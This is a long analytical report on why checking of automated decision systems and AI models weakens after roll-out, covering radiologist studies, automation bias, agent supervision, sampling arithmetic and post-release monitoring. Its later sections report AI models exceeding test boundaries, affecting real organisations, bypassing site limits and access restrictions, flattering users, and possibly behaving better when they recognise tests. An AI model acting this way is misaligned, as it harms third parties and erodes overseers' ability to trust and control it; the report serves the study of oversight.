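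Other research tests how well people find rare targets. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Half of the added cases showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1 per cent of all the cases the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

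Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations for such a difference. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they want before they report one. If H is the share of targets they find and F the share of false alarms,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory. With these figures, c comes to about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists wanted more evidence when cancer was rare. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8, although the two settings differed in other ways and the difference in false alarms could be chance.

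Across many experiments, people miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The size of the shift is probably exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was easy.

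After a supplier improves a system, the system makes fewer errors and usually performs more steadily. The rare-target experiments and the flight simulation both suggest that reviewers will then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and misses 12 per cent of the errors, as the radiologists did in the laboratory, so 12 get through. After an upgrade, only ten outputs are wrong and the reviewer misses 30 per cent of them, so three get through. The public is better off even though the checking has got worse. But if drift then pushes the number of errors back up to 100 and the reviewer still misses 30 per cent, 30 will get through.

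This prediction is weaker for judgements with no clear right answer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder examples. An official who seldom sees a serious mistake in a claim, and never hears how past decisions turned out, might start treating trivial discrepancies as serious.

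### Officials and algorithmic advice

Unlike a radiologist searching an image, an official usually sees a score or a recommendation that they could defer to. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to such advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

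The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, run shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as the scandal recedes, but a single experiment cannot show whether it does.

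These results are evidence against the idea that officials trust a computer more than a person. They do not show that officials resist bad advice, because someone who follows a mistaken algorithm as often as a mistaken expert would show no automation bias on this test.

Police officers in the Netherlands were similarly selective. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment with a realistic mock predictive policing system, in which officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more. Officers like these would probably reject some faulty advice, but they would also reject correct advice that challenged a prejudice. Human review would miss errors that officers share with the system, and shared errors are likely when a model has learned from officers' past decisions.

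In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued, from the evidence on human reviewers, that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies can legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human reviewer, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to democratic review.

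This argument's claim about legitimacy fits the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the finance ministry stressed that officials, not the model, made the decisions. Its claim about human ability is less settled, because reviewers sometimes catch wrong scores in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a fault that caused Allegheny County's child-welfare tool to display some miscalculated risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

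The screeners could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the score, or has two minutes for each file, lacks that advantage. Correcting a wrong score in one case also does not repair the tool. To get it repaired, someone has to notice that many scores are wrong and tell the people who maintain it.

### How people supervise AI agents

AI agents are language models with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. Users have to decide which actions to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, did this in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time.

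| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift in users' method, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

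That interpretation is plausible, because approving an action does not require reading it. Suppose an agent proposes 50 commands and one of them would delete the wrong folder. After approving 30 harmless commands, a new user is in much the same position as a radiologist who has just read 30 healthy scans, and may approve the dangerous command without reading it. An experienced user might approve nothing by hand but supervise better, by letting all the routine commands run on a copy of the project, looking at the test results and stopping the agent when they seem odd. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. The company responded with Plan Mode, in which a user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent begins.

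But the interruption figures do not show that experienced users catch more errors. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. The rate is also measured per turn, so it could almost double while the rate per action fell slightly. For example, with hypothetical turn lengths, new users who interrupt 5 per cent of 10-action turns would interrupt once every 200 actions, while experienced users who interrupt 9 per cent of 20-action turns would interrupt once every 222.

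The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users do not intervene much more often, which is also a fair description of a four-percentage-point rise. A count of the harmful actions that users let through would distinguish the two readings, but the study does not include one.

Other figures in the study suggest that people supervise harder work less. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the records sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, though people may also review actions in customers' own systems, where Anthropic cannot see them. The agent also provided some oversight itself by stopping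 to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Anthropic sells the product and uses these findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Its argument is reasonable for software, where a user can run the program to see whether it works. The company accepts that the shift may be slower or take a different form where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it, as is often the case when deciding whether a family owes the state money.

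### Remedies for missed errors

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven methods, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

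The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, so Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, spread known targets throughout the task. They compared this with the Australian practice of having two people read each scan and a third settle disagreements. In the new method, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. Raising the share of targets from 4 to 44 per cent took about 71 seeded images for every 100 real ones. Observers then found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity over double reading. The experiments were small, with about 14 initial observers each. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

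*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from students searching for letters. Adding 50 seeded targets to 250 ordinary trials improved the detection of real targets without increasing false alarms. In a second experiment, the students looked for two letters, T and O. When all the seeded targets were one letter, detection of the other did not improve. An agency that seeds its files with last year's typical errors might therefore improve its reviewers' detection of only those errors, even though drift and version changes tend to produce new ones.

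Seeding can also measure how well people check, which takes far fewer cases. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method as an audit, and many countries require something similar at airports, where software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners at one European airport spotted 88 per cent of the projected items. The researchers also asked 51 screeners how often the images contained artefacts or unrealistic scenes. Obvious fakes are easier to find, so a high score on seeded cases is reassuring only if they are as hard to spot as real ones.

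Feedback can make checking worse. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right was associated with a larger shift towards answering "absent". When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback that concentrates on misses can have the opposite effect. In one mammography experiment they describe, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer. An office that told reviewers only about the errors they had missed would probably catch more errors but also open more needless investigations. To find those misses, it would first have to recheck a sample of the cases the reviewers had passed.

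The evidence on rotation comes mainly from another flight simulation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave some participants manual control of an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. These participants later detected more of the automation's failures than those who had never taken over. A benefits office could copy this by having reviewers decide some cases without seeing the system's answer. Moving staff between desks is a different measure and could do harm if the people who know a system's quirks leave.

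Requiring staff to give reasons works best when it applies whether they agree or disagree with the system. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. But many agencies require an explanation or a supervisor's signature only when staff override the system. Accepting the system's answer is then the quickest way to finish a file, so few overrides may reflect the extra paperwork more than the system's accuracy.

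### From half-hour sessions to years of routine work

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and many used students who faced no consequences for mistakes. An official may review the same kind of file for years, under speed targets, among colleagues who have formed their own view of what needs checking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, far longer than a laboratory session.

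The short tasks could understate or overstate how often people miss targets in real work. Laboratory targets are usually much more common than real ones. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, whereas cancer is present in about 0.3 per cent of screening mammograms. Misses could therefore be more frequent in real work than in the experiments. But the experiments often gave constant feedback, which may exaggerate the effect of low prevalence compared with workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. Long experience may also teach reviewers where a system tends to fail, as it perhaps did for the call screeners in Allegheny County.

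The radiologists' nine months of real work are the best evidence that the rare-target effect exists outside the laboratory, but Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as a single observer and did not track whether anyone's detection rate changed. An agency could test whether checking weakens over time by inserting a few realistic known errors each month from the first day of roll-out and comparing how many its reviewers catch in the first and fourth years.

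## Theories of why checking falls behind as use grows

The simplest explanation for weak checking after roll-out is that the number of cases grows much faster than the budget for reviewers, so staff examine a shrinking share of the decisions. This often happens, but the share matters much less than one might expect. Other explanations concern what politicians, the public and agencies gain or lose by checking.

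### How many checks a large system needs

Suppose a system gets a proportion p of its cases wrong, and an agency picks n cases at random and establishes the truth of each. The chance that a single check finds no error is 1 − p, and the chance that all n find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The total number of cases does not appear in the formula. If one case in 1,000 is wrong, p is 0.001, and two systems of very different size compare as follows:

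| Cases a year | Expected errors | Chance of seeing an error in 200 checks | Chance in 3,000 checks | Share of cases covered by 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 18% | 95% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 18% | 95% | 0.3% |

The formula slightly understates the chance for the smaller system, where 3,000 checks cover almost a third of all cases. The exact chance is about 97 per cent.

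Scale alone therefore does not make sampling unaffordable. If a check costs €20, 3,000 checks cost €60,000, or €6 per case in the smaller system and 6 cents in the larger one. But slow discovery does more harm in a large system. If staff spread the 3,000 checks evenly over the year, they will find the first error after about four months on average. By then the smaller system will have made about 3 errors and the larger one about 333. This is a good reason to check more cases as a system grows, but not to keep checking the same share.

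The number of checks rises steeply when one sample is not enough. An agency that wants the same 95 per cent chance of seeing an error for each of ten groups of claimants in each quarter needs 3,000 × 10 × 4, or 120,000, checks a year. If the supplier installs a new version mid-quarter, that version needs its own sample too. A larger system has an advantage here because it has more cases to sample. In a system with 10,000 cases a year, even if staff checked every case, each group would have only about 250 cases a quarter, and the chance of seeing an error in any one of those sets would be 22 per cent.

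Finding out whether a decision was right also takes a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes a file, 3,000 checks take 750 hours, or roughly half of one employee's year. If an officer has to obtain payroll records from an employer and each file takes a day, the same sample would occupy about 14 people for a year, and the sample of 120,000 would occupy about 545.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss 30 per cent, as tired or complacent reviewers may, the chance of finding an error in 3,000 checks drops from 95 to 88 per cent. A change in the error rate is harder to detect than a single error. If the rate doubled, reviewers would find about six errors in 3,000 checks instead of three. But they would also find six or more in about one year in twelve if the rate had not changed.

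Cost does not fully explain why checking falls behind. If it did, checking would be weakest where finding the truth is most expensive, and agencies would use any cheap test they had. Rotterdam had a script for testing its welfare model for bias but did not run it, and neither the number of cases nor the price of a check can explain that.

### Relying on complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, based their explanation on what politicians want. They compared routine inspection to police patrols and complaint-driven oversight to fire alarms. According to Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), the argument assumes that members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Inspections take time and cover many matters that no voter cares about. Legislators need less effort to give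 citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then step in when someone objects. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators would prefer alarms, and that this preference was a sensible approach to overseeing agencies rather than neglect.

The theory is about legislators and does not discuss pilots, but it plausibly applies to them. A pilot affects few people, so officials who want to know how it is going have to inspect it themselves. A national system affects enough people to generate a steady flow of complaints, so officials can let inspections lapse. If this is right, inspections should decline soon after a complaints procedure opens, and politicians should respond quickly to loud complaints. Allegheny County is a counterexample to the first prediction, since it kept commissioning studies of its child-welfare tool. In the Robodebt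 case, contrary to the second prediction, the government kept averaging incomes long after recipients had identified the fault.

In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. This weakens the theory that legislators mostly wait for complaints before acting, though Selin calls the analysis exploratory, and some of the extra activity may be a response to complaints. Magazinnik also cites the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies can shape procedures in their own favour. An agency that designs its own complaints process could make it hard for people to complain.

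Complaints are a poor measure of how many errors a system makes, because some groups are much less likely than others to notice a wrong decision or object to it. Suppose a system makes errors in the cases of 100 homeowners and 300 recent migrants, and 30 per cent of those homeowners complain but only 5 per cent of those migrants do. The agency receives 30 complaints from homeowners and 15 from migrants, and might conclude that homeowners have the bigger problem, even though three times as many migrants were affected.

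Complaints also miss wrongful approvals. Clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but not when it grants one, even by mistake, according to an analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast described in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021). An agency that tried only to reduce complaints could approve everyone. People may also complain too much. In a model of appeal courts that Cameron and Gordon discuss, a higher court learns to ignore a judge's alarms if the judge raises them over every small deviation.

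But complaints can find errors that a sample would miss. If one decision in 100,000 is badly wrong, a system that handles a million cases a year makes ten such errors a year. A random sample of 3,000 cases has a 3 per cent chance of including one. If half the victims complain, the agency hears of five. Complaints therefore work best for rare, serious errors that victims can recognise, such as a stopped payment or a driverless car blocking the street. Complaints also have to be easy to verify. Cameron and Gordon reach that conclusion about election challengers who accuse incumbents, and it applies at least as well to a claimant who has lost the payslip that was their only evidence. Someone also has to compare complaints across offices and have the power to act on a pattern.

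### The decline of public attention

Complaints get more response while the public is interested. Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that this interest follows a cycle. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. As people gradually realise what a solution would cost, they become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue.

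Downs thought this happened mainly to problems with three features. They hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful group, and they are not exciting enough to hold attention for long. Wrongful benefit debts fit this description well, since few people receive them, taxpayers expect savings from the system that issues them, and there is little for television to show.

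Downs expected a problem to get more attention after the period of alarm than before it, because the agencies and programmes founded during the alarm would survive. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 events between 1933 and mid-1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In policy areas where this activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

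That figure is probably too high, because the last "decade" in the data lasted twelve and a half years. Peters and Hogwood list transport as one of the areas that were more active after their peak, but their own counts fall from about 2.2 events a year before the 1960s to 1.8 a year afterwards. The data also record reorganisations rather than inspections, so they would not show if a watchdog kept its name and legal powers but lost half its inspectors.

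If public attention drives checking, a scandal should lead to new checks that later weaken but don't disappear. Checks that lapse even though the public never took an interest would count against the theory, as would checks that continue at full strength long after the headlines stop. The first kind is probably common, since most automated systems never make the news. Downs's cycle can help explain what happens after a scandal, but it explains little about why an office that never had one stops sampling its files.

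### How warning signs become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA, where staff knew about the warning signs and discussed them regularly. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket, and lost Columbia in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing during launch. In both cases engineers had seen the same kind of damage on earlier flights and had come to accept it, a process that Vaughan's *System Effects* calls the normalisation of deviance.

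The shuttle's design allowed for neither problem. After the first incident, engineers analysed the damage and decided that the shuttle could tolerate it, and flights continued. That decision became the precedent for the next one. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers then treated each new incident as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each safe return as a reason to accept slightly worse damage.

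Vaughan identifies three features of the evidence that made this easier. The signals were mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one. Some were weak, because they came from unusual conditions that engineers did not expect to recur. Others became routine through repetition. Senior managers could have stopped the flights, but they relied on the project engineers for information and mostly confirmed the engineers' conclusions.

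NASA also reduced its checks when it stopped regarding the shuttle as experimental, which it did in 1982, when it declared the shuttle operational after four test flights. Until 1983, the project offices had to report all problems and trends with flight-critical hardware to the managers of the shuttle programme. NASA then cut the requirement so that it no longer covered flight safety problems or trends. Martin Raines, the safety director who had submitted the change, later explained that the old rules were not productive for the "operational phase". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quoted this explanation and found it hard to understand why anyone had approved the change.

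Engineers found one O-ring problem in the space shuttle boosters' field joints during the first nine flights, but more than half of the next sixteen flights had one. Nobody put the figures together, though the trend was clear. One likely cause of the problems was that NASA had doubled the pressure it used to test the joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the seals.

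A benefits office could drift in the same way. If 2 per cent of its decisions are wrong in the first year, 3 per cent in the second and 4 per cent in the third, a manager who compares each year only with the one before will see a small change each time, even though the rate has doubled. Comparing every year with a limit set during the pilot would reveal the rise.

Vaughan's theory predicts that staff will record the same fault repeatedly and classify it as less and less serious. Records showing that nobody had noticed the fault, or that officials understood the danger and hid it, would count against the theory. Vaughan rejects concealment as an explanation for the shuttle accidents, whereas two inquiries found deliberate deception in Robodebt. Vaughan acknowledges that normalisation mainly affects ambiguous faults, since NASA did halt flights for faults that clearly threatened the shuttle,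 such as a cracked fuel duct. Because the evidence comes from two disasters, it cannot show how often organisations accept a small fault and turn out to be right.

### Pilots that promote a decision

Research on English policy pilots casts doubt on an assumption behind the theories so far, that someone once checked the system properly. In *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) examined three health and social care programmes, which tried partnerships to keep older people out of hospital, personal budgets for social care, and remote monitoring of patients at home. According to Ettelt and Mays's slides, *Policy piloting as policy learning* (2014), the programmes had budgets of £60 million, £5 million and £30 million, and the research drew on 55 documents and 31 interviews with policymakers, site managers and evaluators.

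The team identified four purposes of a pilot: to test a policy, to start carrying it out, to demonstrate it to others, and to learn how to improve it. Bailey, summarising this work, notes that the purposes tend to shift over time and that policymakers assume they can pursue them together. But the purposes can conflict. A site chosen to demonstrate success will have keen managers and extra help, so it is a bad place to learn how the policy would work elsewhere. Two of the three programmes included randomised trials, and in *Policy experiments* (2015), Ettelt and colleagues argue that policymakers expected trials to confirm the direction they had already chosen.

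A pilot meant to promote a system is likely to measure how many offices have adopted it and how satisfied their managers are, but may never measure its error rate. Without an error rate from the pilot, there is no baseline after roll-out and no measurement worth repeating. If this theory is right, we would expect scrutiny to end once the system's future is secure, and bad results not to delay the roll-out. Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check after a disappointing pilot, which is clear evidence that some pilots are real tests.

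Scrutiny can also end after a sincere pilot. Ettelt and Mays argue in *Policy pilots as public sector projects* (2019) that pilots share many characteristics of other public sector projects, which typically have temporary staff and money. Chicago's risk model lost its support when the grants ran out, regardless of what anyone had intended. Failure to say beforehand what result would stop a pilot is a better sign that it was promotional than the later loss of scrutiny.

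### When less checking is justified

An agency should not keep checking every system as closely as it did in the pilot. Checks take staff away from newer and riskier systems, and some burden the public, as when investigators visit an applicant who has done nothing wrong. If a system has made very few errors for years, each further check is less likely to find one.

The sampling formula can help an agency decide whether to check a system less. If n random checks have found no errors, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean checks the limit is 0.1 per cent. After 200 it is 1.5 per cent, which would allow up to 15,000 errors a year in a system that handles a million cases annually. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. Even if all 24 had been alike, that record was compatible with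 losing almost one flight in eight.

The record also has to consist of checks that established whether the system was right. A year without complaints or accidents is much weaker evidence. The record applies only to the version, users and kinds of case that staff checked. When any of these changes substantially, the agency should return to closer checking until it has a new record.

Cutting the number of checks is safer than abolishing them. Suppose an agency reduces its random checks from 12,000 a year to 3,000 after two good years, and the error rate then jumps from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In about five weeks staff will have checked 300 cases and can expect to find three errors, compared with about one every 15 weeks at the old error rate. The smaller sample is enough to catch a large failure quickly, although it could miss a slow rise or a problem confined to one group. If errors are irreversible,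 as when a child stays in a dangerous home, five weeks may be too long.

Someone also has to be able to increase the checks again, so the agency should decide in advance how many errors will trigger closer scrutiny and keep money and trained staff available for it. NASA hired more safety staff after Challenger, then cut them again as budgets tightened. Vaughan found that the growing number of safe flights had made those cuts seem reasonable.

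## What is monitored once AI models are in wide use

A benefits model does one job for one agency. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may write software for one person and give medical advice to the next, and its developer may replace it within months. Developers test frontier models, the most capable at a given time, before releasing them. Like pilots, these tests are limited and inform a decision about wide use. Much of the evidence about what happens after release comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published several accounts of its own incidents. Its record may therefore look worse than that of a company that publishes nothing.

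### How a pre-release test differs from a pilot

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic released it (METR, 2026). The model completed some of the 38 tasks it was given from among METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had tested had completed. The tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

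A pilot uses real cases, but testers invent most of the tasks in a pre-release test. In this respect the test is closer to Amsterdam's first trial of Smart Check, which had no consequences for applicants and did not predict how the model would perform in live use. Rao and colleagues also warn that controlled tests cannot reproduce all the ways people will use an AI system.

Like small pilots, such tests can miss rare faults. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, testers who run 10,000 conversations have a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. With 100 million public conversations a day, the model will give such advice about 100 times a day.

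A model can also respond differently to identical instructions, so one run of a test proves little. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of those runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If every run carried the same risk, a tester would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run, and a 31 per cent chance in five.

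In that exercise the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. This is a sensible way to learn what a model can do, but the institute tested a different system from the one most customers use.

Some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave better then than in real use. The Dutch benefits model, by contrast, scored an application the same way whether or not anyone was studying it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Monitoring ordinary use can show whether a model behaves worse outside tests, unless the model can also tell when someone is monitoring it.

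Frequent updates quickly make test results outdated. The August report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. The reviews came much faster than RAND's study of Chicago's first list, which took almost three and a half years, but Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5, since 15 July.

A public agency usually loses its comparison group at roll-out, but the developer of an online service can still create one by giving each update to a random share of users. Comparing those users with everyone else reveals only the faults that the developer thinks to measure.

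### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It released the update on 25 April. Users soon complained in public that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company described these events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

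Complaints led to a quick fix here because a great many people noticed the same obvious change at once and OpenAI could restore the old version. A milder change might have lasted much longer. Few people will report flattery because it pleases them, just as few benefit claimants report an overpayment. A properly designed comparison also failed to detect the fault, because users' approval was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them.

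### What developers look at after release

Developers analyse how people use their models, search for misuse, collect reports from users and review incidents. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, groups conversations by subject so that staff can see patterns without reading individual exchanges. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's designers accept that it cannot reveal the full effects of AI on society or establish what a user intended. A locksmith and a burglar, for instance, may ask the same question about a lock. Broad groups protect users' privacy but can hide a rare and harmful use.

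Developers look for misuse with classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and suspect. This works only while the developer or a partner runs the model. Once people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer may not see how they use it at all and cannot take it back. One participant in NIST's workshops said that many organisations did not check whether people were altering their models to produce child abuse material.

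User reports can reveal problems that a classifier was never designed to find, but the users who submit them are not representative of all users. A workshop participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy users to answer them.

Incident reviews are more thorough, provided that staff search the right records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January.

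The fourth incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, until staff found it while preparing records for an outside reviewer. An outside review can expose gaps before the reviewer has read anything, because the company has to work out which records it has.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including records from training and many other tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four known incidents are too few to test a search well, because a search that missed 30 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

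In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified each agency.

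Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An organisation that receives a form from a model may mistake it for an ordinary submission and have no reason to complain. Probably only the developer, which has the record of what its model did, could trace the form to the model.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Both changes protect the public, but they make the tests less like ordinary use, in which agents browse the web. Developers will have to rely more on monitoring after release to find this kind of behaviour.

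### The obstacles that NIST recorded

NIST AI 800-4 broadly surveys why such monitoring is difficult. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements, along with extracts from the papers, into six categories of monitoring.

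| Category | Question it answers | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to compare with its outputs |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Records scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Little knowledge of who uses it and what they want |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Models that may behave deceptively under monitoring |
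| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Complicated policies that keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit, and harms spread thinly over many people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Researchers may therefore have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other. The survey records what experts consider difficult and does not measure how many companies monitor their models or how well. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

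Workshop participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks. One said developers need customers' support to build it, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay for the extra feature. Others mentioned pressure to move fast and the lack of reward for reporting incidents. A company that publishes a fault faces embarrassment and perhaps legal risk, while its competitors learn from the fault without facing either.

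Many AI outputs also lack what engineers call ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer. An officer can settle a disputed benefit debt with a payslip, but someone who gets wrong tax advice from a chatbot may not find out until the following year, and is unlikely to return to the conversation to report it. Rao and colleagues cite research reporting that such records are often late, costly or unavailable after a model is released. Without them, a developer can see that a model's answers have changed but not whether they have become worse.

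Human review cannot keep up when a model gains users faster than its developer can train reviewers. Some papers in the survey express doubt that people can follow a complex system's work in real time at all. Customers who run agents supervise them to some extent, but with the same weaknesses that human reviewers showed in the experiments.

The information is also divided among companies. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model, the bank receives the complaints but may not know when the model has changed. The model's developer knows about the change but not what happened to the bank's customers. Neither can easily connect a rise in complaints to a new version unless they share records, which contracts and privacy promises may prevent.

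Workshop participants did not agree on how often to repeat tests or what should trigger a new test. One participant said that outside evaluations are often one-off events and asked how to build something lasting. Frontier models resemble public pilots in this respect, because the outside evaluators of pilots usually leave after a final report.

### Monitors that grow with use

Developers can use software to make up for the shortage of reviewers. A caseworker can read only so many files in a day, but an automated monitor can check every conversation. If running the monitor costs 2 per cent as much as running the model it checks, that proportion will stay about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

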